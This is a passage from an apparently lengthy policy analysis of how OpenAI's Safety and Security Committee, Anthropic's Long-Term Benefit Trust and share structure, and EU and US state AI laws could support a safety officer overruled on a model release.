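On the first day of the refused-release case, the suspended officer would need to reach the committee. The memorandum gives safety staff no right to contact Kolter or any other member, whereas the director of Naval Reactors can go directly to both Secretaries. The officer could still write to Kolter, and the committee might notice the dispute itself if the model had to pass its final review. The committee could then order the release stopped. Its speed would depend on its rules for calling a meeting and voting,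 which OpenAI has not published.

The committee could do less about the officer's suspension. The chief executive or the company's board would decide whether to reinstate the officer. If the board refused, the Foundation could replace the company's directors with people who would. That would take six of the Foundation's eleven votes, so at least four Foundation directors who also sat on the company's board would have to join Kolter and Christiano. Removing much of a board to reinstate one executive would be an extraordinary step, and the chief executive could reasonably expect the Foundation not to take it.

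| What the officer needs | Who decides | How many also sit on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| A halt to the release | The SSC | All except Kolter and Christiano |
| Staff and test records, if management refuses them | The Foundation's board | Nine of eleven |
| New company directors | The Foundation's board | Nine of eleven |
| The job back | The chief executive or the company's board | All of the board |

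The committee's best tactic would be to refuse to clear the model until it had heard the officer's reasons and seen the test records. The suspension would then be less useful to the chief executive, who still could not release the model. This would work only if the committee's approval right covered the model and the committee was willing to delay the release.

If the company released the model anyway, the Foundation could sue to enforce its contract, provided that its board voted to do so. It would also need lawyers who did not answer to the chief executive. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company signed California's memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own counsel. An attorney general could pressure the Foundation's directors or seek an emergency order, but would first have to learn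 of the dispute, probably from the officer.

In the following months, management could leave the officer suspended or move the safety tests to a more agreeable executive. The nine directors who sit on both boards could also try to change the committee's membership. They would have to notify California before materially reducing the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require notice before they replace committee members.

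## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) has five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and no seats on its board. They can elect and remove certain directors, who may or may not side with the safety officer, but they can't halt a release or reinstate anyone themselves. By contrast, OpenAI has a committee that can halt a release, though all except two of its members also sit on the company's board.

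How much the Trust can help a safety officer therefore depends on how many of the board's seven votes it can deliver. If the company's founders support management, the Trust can fill three seats by itself but needs four votes to win.

### The case for choosing directors instead of giving orders

Anthropic explained in 2023 that a public-benefit charter does not make directors accountable to the public, since shareholders still elect them. It wanted directors to have different incentives at "key junctures" when its decisions would affect people far beyond the company.

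Anthropic created Class T stock, which carries no economic rights but lets the trustees elect directors. According to Morley and colleagues, the company's outside lawyers, the number of these directors would rise gradually. Those directors would sit on an ordinary board and run the company with its other members.

The main advantage of this design is stability. *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, which TheWrap published two weeks after Sam Altman's dismissal, quotes Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust. She said the company did not want to fall apart, although she could imagine a crisis like OpenAI's there.

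An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)", even after it gained the right to elect most of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no direct power of dismissal in the 2026 prospectus either.

The trustees cannot dismiss a chief executive themselves, but if they elected a board majority that agreed with them, those directors could. However, directors owe their duties to the company, and the trustees can't tell them how to vote. If a director disappoints the trustees, their remedy is to elect somebody else.

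### The trustees

One of the first trustees was Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. The Trust now has few people with his background. Its recent appointments include the following:

- Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, as Anthropic noted when he joined.
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who helped lead California's working group on frontier AI, according to Anthropic.
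- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and former dean of science, who joined on 21 October 2026.

CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* also lists Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization, was chair when Cuéllar arrived.

The blogger thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, and it matters in a technical dispute, because trustees who cannot judge whether a model is dangerous will have to decide whom to believe. Some of their experience would still help. Bernanke, for example, ran an institution that the law protects from political pressure, and he had to make large decisions quickly during the 2008 financial crisis.

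Management does not choose the trustees. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to Anthropic's published description, quoted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). A chief executive who lost a dispute would have no direct way to replace them. The short terms are a weakness, though, because a trustee who took an unpopular position might need the votes of less determined colleagues within a year to keep the seat.

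When loops wrote in October, the agreement that governs the Trust was still unpublished, as was a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the Trust can elect. Outsiders could not rule out further conditions on how the trustees are chosen.

The trustees have fewer financial conflicts of interest than most guardians. According to an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News, they cannot sell the Class T share or profit from it, and Anthropic's filing describes arrangements meant to minimize their exposure to the company's financial performance. This removes the most obvious reason for a trustee to prefer a release. But the Trust may still be unable to pay for a long dispute. If it relied on Anthropic to pay for lawyers and technical advisers, it would have the same problem as the Ben & Jerry's directors, who alleged that Unilever had stopped paying them.

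### What the trustees learn, and when

Anthropic has to notify the Trust before taking certain actions, and loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. He presumes the notice is meant to let the Trust try to stop such actions through its directors. An ordinary product release may not count as transferring a model, and suspending an executive certainly doesn't. The trustees might therefore hear about a refused release only from the officer or a friendly director.

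The Trust also has a role in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. *The Filing*, a thesythesis.ai blog post and so a fairly weak source, says the Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. According to CNA, the Trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks.

An outside review would give the trustees evidence not written by management, and it would be most useful well before a dispute. Advice from the trustees is less useful, because a chief executive who has already overruled the safety officer can listen to all five of them and still release the model.

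### From one seat in five to a disputed majority

At the end of 2023, the Trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and Anthropic planned to raise this to three in stages. An earlier version of its certificate of incorporation set the last stage for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fixed date was a sensible precaution, because without it a reluctant board might have postponed the last stage by delaying its determination.

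By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the certificate that loops examined reserved four of them for directors elected by the Trust. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors holding preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust's directors were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic had announced that the Trust appointed Narasimhan, while loops inferred by elimination that Liddell was a Trust director.

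Jay Kreps resigned from the Trust's fourth seat in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and more than four months later nobody had replaced him. That left three directors on each side, and the certificate let the chief executive break a tie.

Shortly before the listing, the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but it elected fewer directors than it could have. The reasons may be innocent. Few people understand the industry without having a conflict of interest, and the trustees may also have been waiting for the new structure. Even so, a safety officer who needed a fourth vote that summer could not have got it from a director elected by the Trust.

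### The founders' share and the listing

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of stock for its seven co-founders, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. An earlier Information report, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, said the company's leaders had never had extra voting power. The company filed its registration statement on 26 October and listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November.

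The filing created five classes of common stock, and only one was for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, pointed out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General shareholder matters, one vote per share |
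| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| T | The Trust | The election and removal of Class T directors |

Class F is a single share that keeps 50.1% of the vote however many Class A shares the company issues, so raising money doesn't dilute the founders' control. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the share, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted.

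The founders also have ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's individual voting power after the offering at 1.6%. That is 11.2% for all seven, and adding the Class F share gives them about 61% of the general vote if they all vote the same way.

A good argument for this arrangement is that investors who disliked a costly refusal could not elect new directors to reverse it, even if the share price fell. The founders left OpenAI in 2020, and in a filing quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

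But the safety officer's immediate opponent, the chief executive, is one of the seven. The Class F share protects the company against outside investors much better than it protects the officer against management. In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) similarly expects the share to protect long-term research while concentrating authority in a small group.

### Counting the board's seven votes

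After the listing, the Trust elects three directors by itself. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders can choose all of them because they have more than half of that vote. The Associated Press reported that the Trust nominates the seventh director, but that nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are likely to control that committee.

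Anthropic says that the Class T directors "together will constitute a majority" of the board, which is correct if the seventh director is included. But on the published terms, the listing weakened the Trust. Before the listing, the certificate gave the Trust four seats without mentioning a committee's consent. Now the Trust has three such seats and a share in choosing a fourth director.

Suppose the chief executive overrides the safety officer and the three directors elected by shareholders support him.

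| How the other directors vote | For the officer | For management | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Trust's three and the seventh support the officer | 4 | 3 | The board reverses the override |
| The Trust's three support the officer, the seventh supports management | 3 | 4 | The override stands |
| The Trust's three support the officer, the seventh seat is empty | 3 | 3 | The override stands |
| One of the Trust's three supports management | 3 at most | 4 at least, with every seat filled | The override stands |

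The officer needs all four votes that the founders do not control. If each of those four directors has an 80% chance of supporting the officer, and they decide independently, the chance of winning all four votes is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If one of the four, the seventh director, is instead equally likely to support either side, the chance falls to about 26%.

A tied board vote leaves in place any action the chief executive has already taken, because the board needs a majority to reverse it. The earlier certificate would also have let him break the tie, unless he had a conflict of interest. If a disputed release needed the board's approval, a tie would block it, provided that the chief executive had no casting vote.

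The rule for the seventh seat is close to mutual concurrence, the rule that protects the director of Naval Reactors. Neither the Trust nor the committee can remove the seventh director without the other's agreement, so this director could vote against both of them and stay. This is probably the best-protected position at Anthropic, and a safety officer would benefit from the same terms.

However, the same rule gives the founders a reason to leave the seat empty. The Navy and the Energy Department both need somebody to run their reactors, so neither gains much from refusing every candidate. But at Anthropic, a nominating committee that turned down each of the Trust's nominees would keep the board split three to three, which suits management. A time limit would fix this. For example, the Trust could be allowed to fill the seat alone if it had been empty for 60 days.

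The Trust's directors may have money at stake, even though the trustees don't. Hastings had 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price of $83. A charitable fund he set up had expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more, and Liddell was considering buying $3 million, according to Financial Express. If they bought these shares, a 5% fall in the price would cost the fund up to $15 million and Liddell about $150,000. These sums are unlikely to decide how wealthy people vote on a serious danger, but in a doubtful case they would make delay a little less attractive.

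### If the founders disagree with each other

If the founders split, Dario and Daniela Amodei have two of the seven votes that control the Class F share, so they need only two of the other five founders for a majority. The safety officer would need four of those five. If each of the five were equally likely to take either side, independently of the rest, the officer would get at least four in 6 of 32 cases, or about 19%.

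Four founders who supported the officer could use the Class F share to replace the directors elected by shareholders, including the chief executive. Their choices and the Trust's three directors would then hold six of the seven seats. Replacing the directors would probably take longer than two weeks, but the chief executive would know it was possible. The other founders could therefore be much stronger backers than the Trust.

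It is hard to say how likely they are to use that power. The Straits Times describes the seven as a close group who have stayed united since founding the company, and some met more than a decade ago. Their sense of mission might make them take a warning seriously, but loyalty might make them trust Dario Amodei's judgement over the officer's. Each also has roughly 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a 1% fall in the share price would cost each about $200 million on paper. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would reduce the personal loss to about $40 million.

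An officer who was also a founder would be in a stronger position. Two of the seven founders, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, have served as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. A founder suspended from that post would keep his vote on the Class F share. The next officer, however, might be an ordinary employee without this protection. The Navy had the same problem when Rickover's successors needed authority that did not depend on his personal standing.

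### The board's committees

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. A few directors who regularly discuss the company's models could examine the officer's evidence more closely than a full board could, and meet sooner. They could also get to know the officer before any dispute, which would make a later warning more credible.

A board normally creates its own committees and can change their members or take back their powers. Unless Anthropic's documents protect this committee, four directors who supported management could overrule its conclusions or replace its members. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is better protected because it belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's.

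The nominating committee matters more to the vote count. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is a member. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to oversee nominations, which would keep a company's president off the committee. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors, and Anthropic says in its filing that it qualifies. An executive who may be a party to a dispute over a release can therefore help choose the director who casts the deciding vote.

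### Who can overrule or end the Trust

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, raised the main doubt about the Trust in its first years. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he observed that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The company also had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders opposed.

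Stein-Perlman later obtained the certificate of incorporation, which gave some of the missing numbers. One route to changing the Trust's powers required 75% of the shareholder vote, rising to 85% after the Trust had gained its full share of the board. These thresholds were high enough to protect the trustees from a few annoyed investors, but offered less protection against a general revolt, which a very expensive refusal might cause. Fried and Reiter recommend this kind of investor power as a check on guardians.

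The certificate seems to have stopped allowing other shareholders to override the Trust by October 2026, as loops found no such provision in the amended version. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. Delaware law also generally gives a class of shares a separate vote on charter amendments that would harm its special rights, so changing the certificate against the Trust's wishes would be difficult. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in its unpublished agreement, and expected another change to the certificate just before the listing.

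The registration statement appeared less than three weeks later. thezvi, who read it in full, reports that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees vote through their Class E shares, and how many votes each employee has depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

The threat to the Trust now comes from Anthropic's founders and employees, who are much closer to management than public investors are. Public investors can't reach a majority of the general vote without the founders, let alone 85%. If they are unhappy, they can sell their shares, but they can't remove the trustees.

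At OpenAI in 2023, employees defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's new structure gives its staff, who numbered about 5,300 in September 2026, a formal vote in a similar conflict. This would help a safety officer whom the staff trusted, because the founders could not overrule the Trust without the staff's support. An unpopular officer might face opposition from both the founders and the staff.

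Weighting the votes by charitable pledges gives more influence to people whose own wealth depends less on the release, because they have promised to give their shares away. It also favours those with a lot of stock to pledge, who are likely to have joined early and to know the founders well. A fall in the share price would still leave less money for the charities they chose. On balance the weighting probably helps a safety officer slightly, though nobody has seen how these employees would vote in a real dispute.

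The arrangement is temporary, since the Class E shares expire when the Class F share does. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but only well after the period in which Anthropic expects the most dramatic advances in AI. If he is right, the Trust will be strongest after the decisions it was created for have been made.

### The absence of a public fight

No public account describes the Trust opposing Anthropic's management, whether by rejecting a release, removing one of its directors or objecting to a change in the company's safety rules. The public record would look the same whether the Trust had never objected or had got its way in private. The Ben & Jerry's directors kept their disagreements with Unilever private for two decades.

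Some critics think the trustees had occasions to object. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing that frontier. The post calls the company's governance, including the Trust, weak, opaque and subject to investors' influence.

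The complaint about opacity is well supported, since the Trust's agreement was unpublished for more than three years. The complaint about investors is weaker after the listing, because the founders took most of the power that investors had lost. The trustees could not enforce an impression given to early investors about frontier models, and they may have agreed with the releases. The episode suggests that the Trust does not treat competition at the frontier as a reason for public confrontation. It is little evidence of how the trustees would respond to a specific warning about a particular model.

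The listing will create more occasions for disagreement. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected it to put increasing pressure on the company's governance. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that public companies face many more questions and tend to answer them, which could be as powerful an incentive as the formal structure. He was more doubtful about the Trust, because it can respond to a decision it dislikes only by replacing directors, and it might not be able to replace enough of them to control the board.

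### The refused release

On the first day, the suspended officer would write to the five trustees and the three directors they elected. The trustees could not pause the release or preserve the officer's access to the model. Their best option would be to ask those directors to demand an emergency board meeting, and to have the officer's evidence ready for it.

If the Trust's three directors agreed with the officer, the Trust could do nothing more by formal means, and the result would depend on the seventh director. If one of the three agreed with management, the trustees could replace that director, but they would need to find a successor, brief them on a technical dispute and hold another vote before the release. A list of people who had already agreed to serve would help, but even a replacement who sided with the officer would only bring the Trust back to three votes.

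The trustees could then go public. A statement by a former chairman of the Federal Reserve that Anthropic was about to release a model over its own safety officer's objections would get the attention of customers, regulators and investors within hours. The trustees could also threaten to resign together. Management would struggle to find replacements with similar reputations, and a company that sells itself on safety would have a lot to lose. Resigning would cost the trustees little money, so their threat is more believable than a threat by investors to lower the value of their own shares. The trustees might still hesitate if they were bound by confidentiality or if the evidence was too dangerous to publish.

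Over the following month, the trustees could ask for an outside review of the model's risks. By then the model would be on the market, unless their directors had won the vote or the publicity had changed the chief executive's mind. A critical review could still lead Anthropic to withdraw the model or add safeguards, and it might persuade some of the other founders that the officer was right.

The officer's job would be harder to save. The Trust has no say in whether an employee stays, and a board that had voted four to three to stop the release might not vote the same way on a personnel matter. A year later, the trustees would probably still be in place, unless the founders and employees had overruled them, but the officer might have been replaced by someone the chief executive chose.

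## Government regulators

Anthropic's trustees can appeal to directors and the public, but they cannot order the company to hold back a model. A regulator can if a statute allows it. If a safety officer were suspended, a regulator could forbid the model's release, punish the company for going ahead, protect the officer from retaliation for disclosing the danger, or protect the officer's post.

A law that protects the safety officer's post would be stronger than one that protects disclosure. Under a law against retaliation, the company can suspend the officer first and defend itself in court later, whereas a law protecting the post would require the company to get permission before suspending the officer.

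Of the four main laws on advanced AI models, the European Union's and California's were in force by early December 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | In force | Can a regulator forbid a release? | Maximum penalty | Protection for disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with enforcement against general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Yes, within the EU | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, under EU whistleblower rules |
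| California's SB 53 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation | Yes, with quick court orders |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million | Apparently only general state law |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | No | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes |

None of the four requires a company to get a regulator's consent before dismissing its safety officer. No AI law elsewhere seems to require this either, although other laws give special protection to data protection officers and some bank risk officers.

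### The EU's power to restrict a model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm to things like public health and safety. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce them a year later.

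Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but a developer that refuses can be fined. If a chief executive overrode a safety officer's refusal to release a model, the Commission could therefore still enforce that refusal in Europe.

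The European Commission would probably act too late to prevent the release. The EU AI Act doesn't make developers wait for approval, and the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with a company before asking it for anything. If the company had published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), a recall would achieve little because anyone could have copied them.

The Commission's power is also limited to the EU. Management could release the model in the United States but not in Europe. This would reduce revenue but might not make the model less dangerous, since people can use it to help with cyberattacks from anywhere.

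The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it. Under its safety chapter, companies should assign responsibility for systemic risk at each level and provide enough money, staff and computing power for the work. They should also have at least one senior executive who monitors how the company manages these risks and does not run research or product development. This role is closer to the proposed safety officer than anything in the American laws, though the code gives the executive no veto.

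The code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including freedom to challenge decisions and no retaliation against workers who report risks to the authorities. A company that suspended its risk executive for objecting would have to explain itself to EU regulators, but the code doesn't entitle the executive to reinstatement. EU whistleblower rules now cover breaches of the AI Act, though an officer employed in San Francisco might struggle to use them.

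### California's protection for the officer

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a model. The act doesn't require state approval for the release or give anyone the power to stop it.

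SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, which would include the safety officer. A developer may not retaliate against them for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a person with authority over them about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. This would cover a written warning to the chief executive, who has authority over the officer.

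An officer who sues can ask for temporary relief immediately. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rule, and an appeal does not pause the order. Once the officer has shown that the warning contributed to the suspension, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have suspended the officer anyway. The officer's odds are far better than those of a shareholder suing over a public-benefit charter.

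But the act protects people who disclose information, and management could claim that it suspended the officer for blocking the release, not for explaining why. The danger must also amount to a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute to the harm in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. An officer who refused over a smaller harm would instead need to show that the company had broken SB 53.

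Anthropic's trustees have no obvious authority over the company's employees, so a warning letter from the officer to them alone might not be protected. The officer should also send the letter to the attorney general and the chief executive. Outside evaluators have less protection than the officer because lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

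The company's framework could give the officer's refusal some legal weight by requiring the officer's approval for every release. Overriding the officer would then breach the framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. However, the company can change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Management could apparently drop the approval rule during a dispute, release the model, and publish and justify the change afterward.

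### What New York and Illinois add

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and lets the office write rules. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, one of the original bill's four aims was to stop developers from firing employees who flag risks. The final act seems to leave this to the state's general whistleblower law. The office's power to write rules might eventually be more useful, because the office could require companies to report when they suspend a senior safety executive, if the act's wording allows it.

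Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The audit must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". An auditor would therefore have to consider whether the safety officer had any real power, and would find it hard to ignore a recent case in which management overruled the officer.

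The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Publication could embarrass a chief executive who had suspended the officer, but because the audits are annual, the report might appear a year after the release.

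Illinois also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because the statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its major owners and its contacts, and the act doesn't let the agency reject a filing because a model is dangerous.

The act bans retaliation in much the same words as SB 53 but lacks California's provisions on quick court orders and the burden of proof, so a fired officer who worked in California would have a better chance of getting the job back.

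### Penalties measured against revenue

Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, or about $84,000 a minute. The maximum penalties look very different when measured in minutes of revenue.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic would take to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, for each day without a disclosure statement | $1,000 | Less than a second |
| California, per violation | $1 million | 12 minutes |
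| New York or Illinois, for a repeat violation | $3 million | 36 minutes |
| EU | 3% of annual turnover | 11 days |

If revenue continued at the same rate for the rest of the year, Anthropic would take in about $44 billion in 2026, and the EU's maximum fine would be about $1.3 billion. The EU bases the maximum on the previous year's turnover, so a fast-growing company would earn it back in fewer than 11 days.

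Suppose a release would earn $500 million. A $1 million fine, even if it were certain, would take away 0.2% of that and give management almost no reason to respect the officer's refusal. The EU fine could change the decision, but only if management thought it had more than about a 38% chance of paying the full $1.3 billion. Management would probably expect a smaller fine, several years of appeals, or both.

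American lawmakers originally proposed much larger penalties. California lawmakers reduced SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original bill allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). That bill would have capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum would have been $100 million, equal to 20 hours of Anthropic's revenue.

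The publicity from a lawsuit can hurt a company more than the fine. If California's attorney general accused Anthropic or OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules by releasing a model, customers and investors would learn that the company had overridden its safety officer. But the attorney general would have to get their attention after the release, when the company could point to weeks of apparently harmless use.

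### Federal attempts to override the states

The state laws may not last in their present form. Federal law can preempt, or override, a state law on the same matter. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

President Trump has tried to override state AI laws for a year. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The White House then asked Congress to preempt state laws it considered too burdensome, and argued that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as already preempted.

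Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these moves is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the President nor the commission has authority to erase state laws. Its argument seems strong, because an executive order directs federal officials and does not repeal state laws. A court could still strike down a particular law.

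Congress could override state protections more easily. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. That list doesn't include retaliation against employees, so California's best protection for a safety officer might survive. Trahan has since proposed letting states keep any rules stricter than the federal ones. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

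A federal law could also help the officer. In June, the same two sponsors circulated a draft that would protect whistleblowers and require audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Licensed auditors would have full access to a developer's records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, about what Anthropic takes in as revenue every 12 minutes. But the draft would also have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI" in a debate reported in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

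### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page commitment to safety controls. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

Each company agreed to monitor its models, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. It also promised to "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). A safety officer could reasonably lead that team and report to the board committee.

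The accord is a promise, though, and gives the government no new power. Kumari explains in *US AI accord* that it is not a law and creates no government-appointed auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The accord doesn't define "empower" and sets no penalty for a company that dismisses the head of the team.

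Breaking a public promise can still hurt a company, and California law may slightly increase the harm. SB 53 forbids a developer to make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company boasted of its empowered safety team after suspending the person who ran it, the attorney general might have a case. The company could answer that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which the act accepts as a defence.

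The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, it would help a safety officer most by defining empowerment to cover dismissal.

### Would the government take the officer's side?

Regulators have the force of the state behind them, which no other possible backer does. The Commission's power to withdraw a model is already stronger than any power Anthropic's trustees have. But that force helps a safety officer only if the government understands the dispute, acts in time and wants the model stopped.

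American regulators are not yet well placed to judge a disputed safety test. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in Illinois they go to the state's emergency management agency. Both agencies know how to handle disasters but probably have few specialists in AI models. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more relevant experience, but developers work with it voluntarily. The June draft would have given it $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year, which is less than one day of Anthropic's revenue.

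Lack of expertise is the easier problem to fix, because a regulator can hire outside evaluators and the safety officer can explain what to look for. Illinois also makes large developers pay the cost of running its law, and the agency estimates each developer's share. A company therefore can't deprive the agency of money by refusing to pay for an investigation it doesn't want.

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control, is harder to prevent. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker claimed that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of rules, the Daily Herald reported. Large technology firms have lobbied Congress to replace state laws with a single federal standard, and state lawmakers cut their proposed penalties by 90% or more.

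This suggests capture but doesn't prove it. Lawmakers may have accepted lower fines because a stricter bill would have failed, as SB 1047 did. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of Illinois's act. Their approval could mean that they found it harmless or that they wanted all their rivals to follow the same rules. The industry also doesn't always win. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) notes that the Senate once rejected a broad plan to override state AI laws by 99 votes to 1.

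A government can also change its position without any lobbying. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that in May 2026 the Trump administration was considering requiring government clearance before the release of some advanced models. A senior economic adviser compared the idea to new drug approval. In June the President ordered a voluntary review instead, and by the end of September he was praising corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A safety officer who took the job in May expecting federal support would have lost most of it in under five months.

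The new Congress could push policy the other way. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. Even if Congress passed a bill granting that authority, Trump could veto it, and a future Congress could repeal it if it became law.

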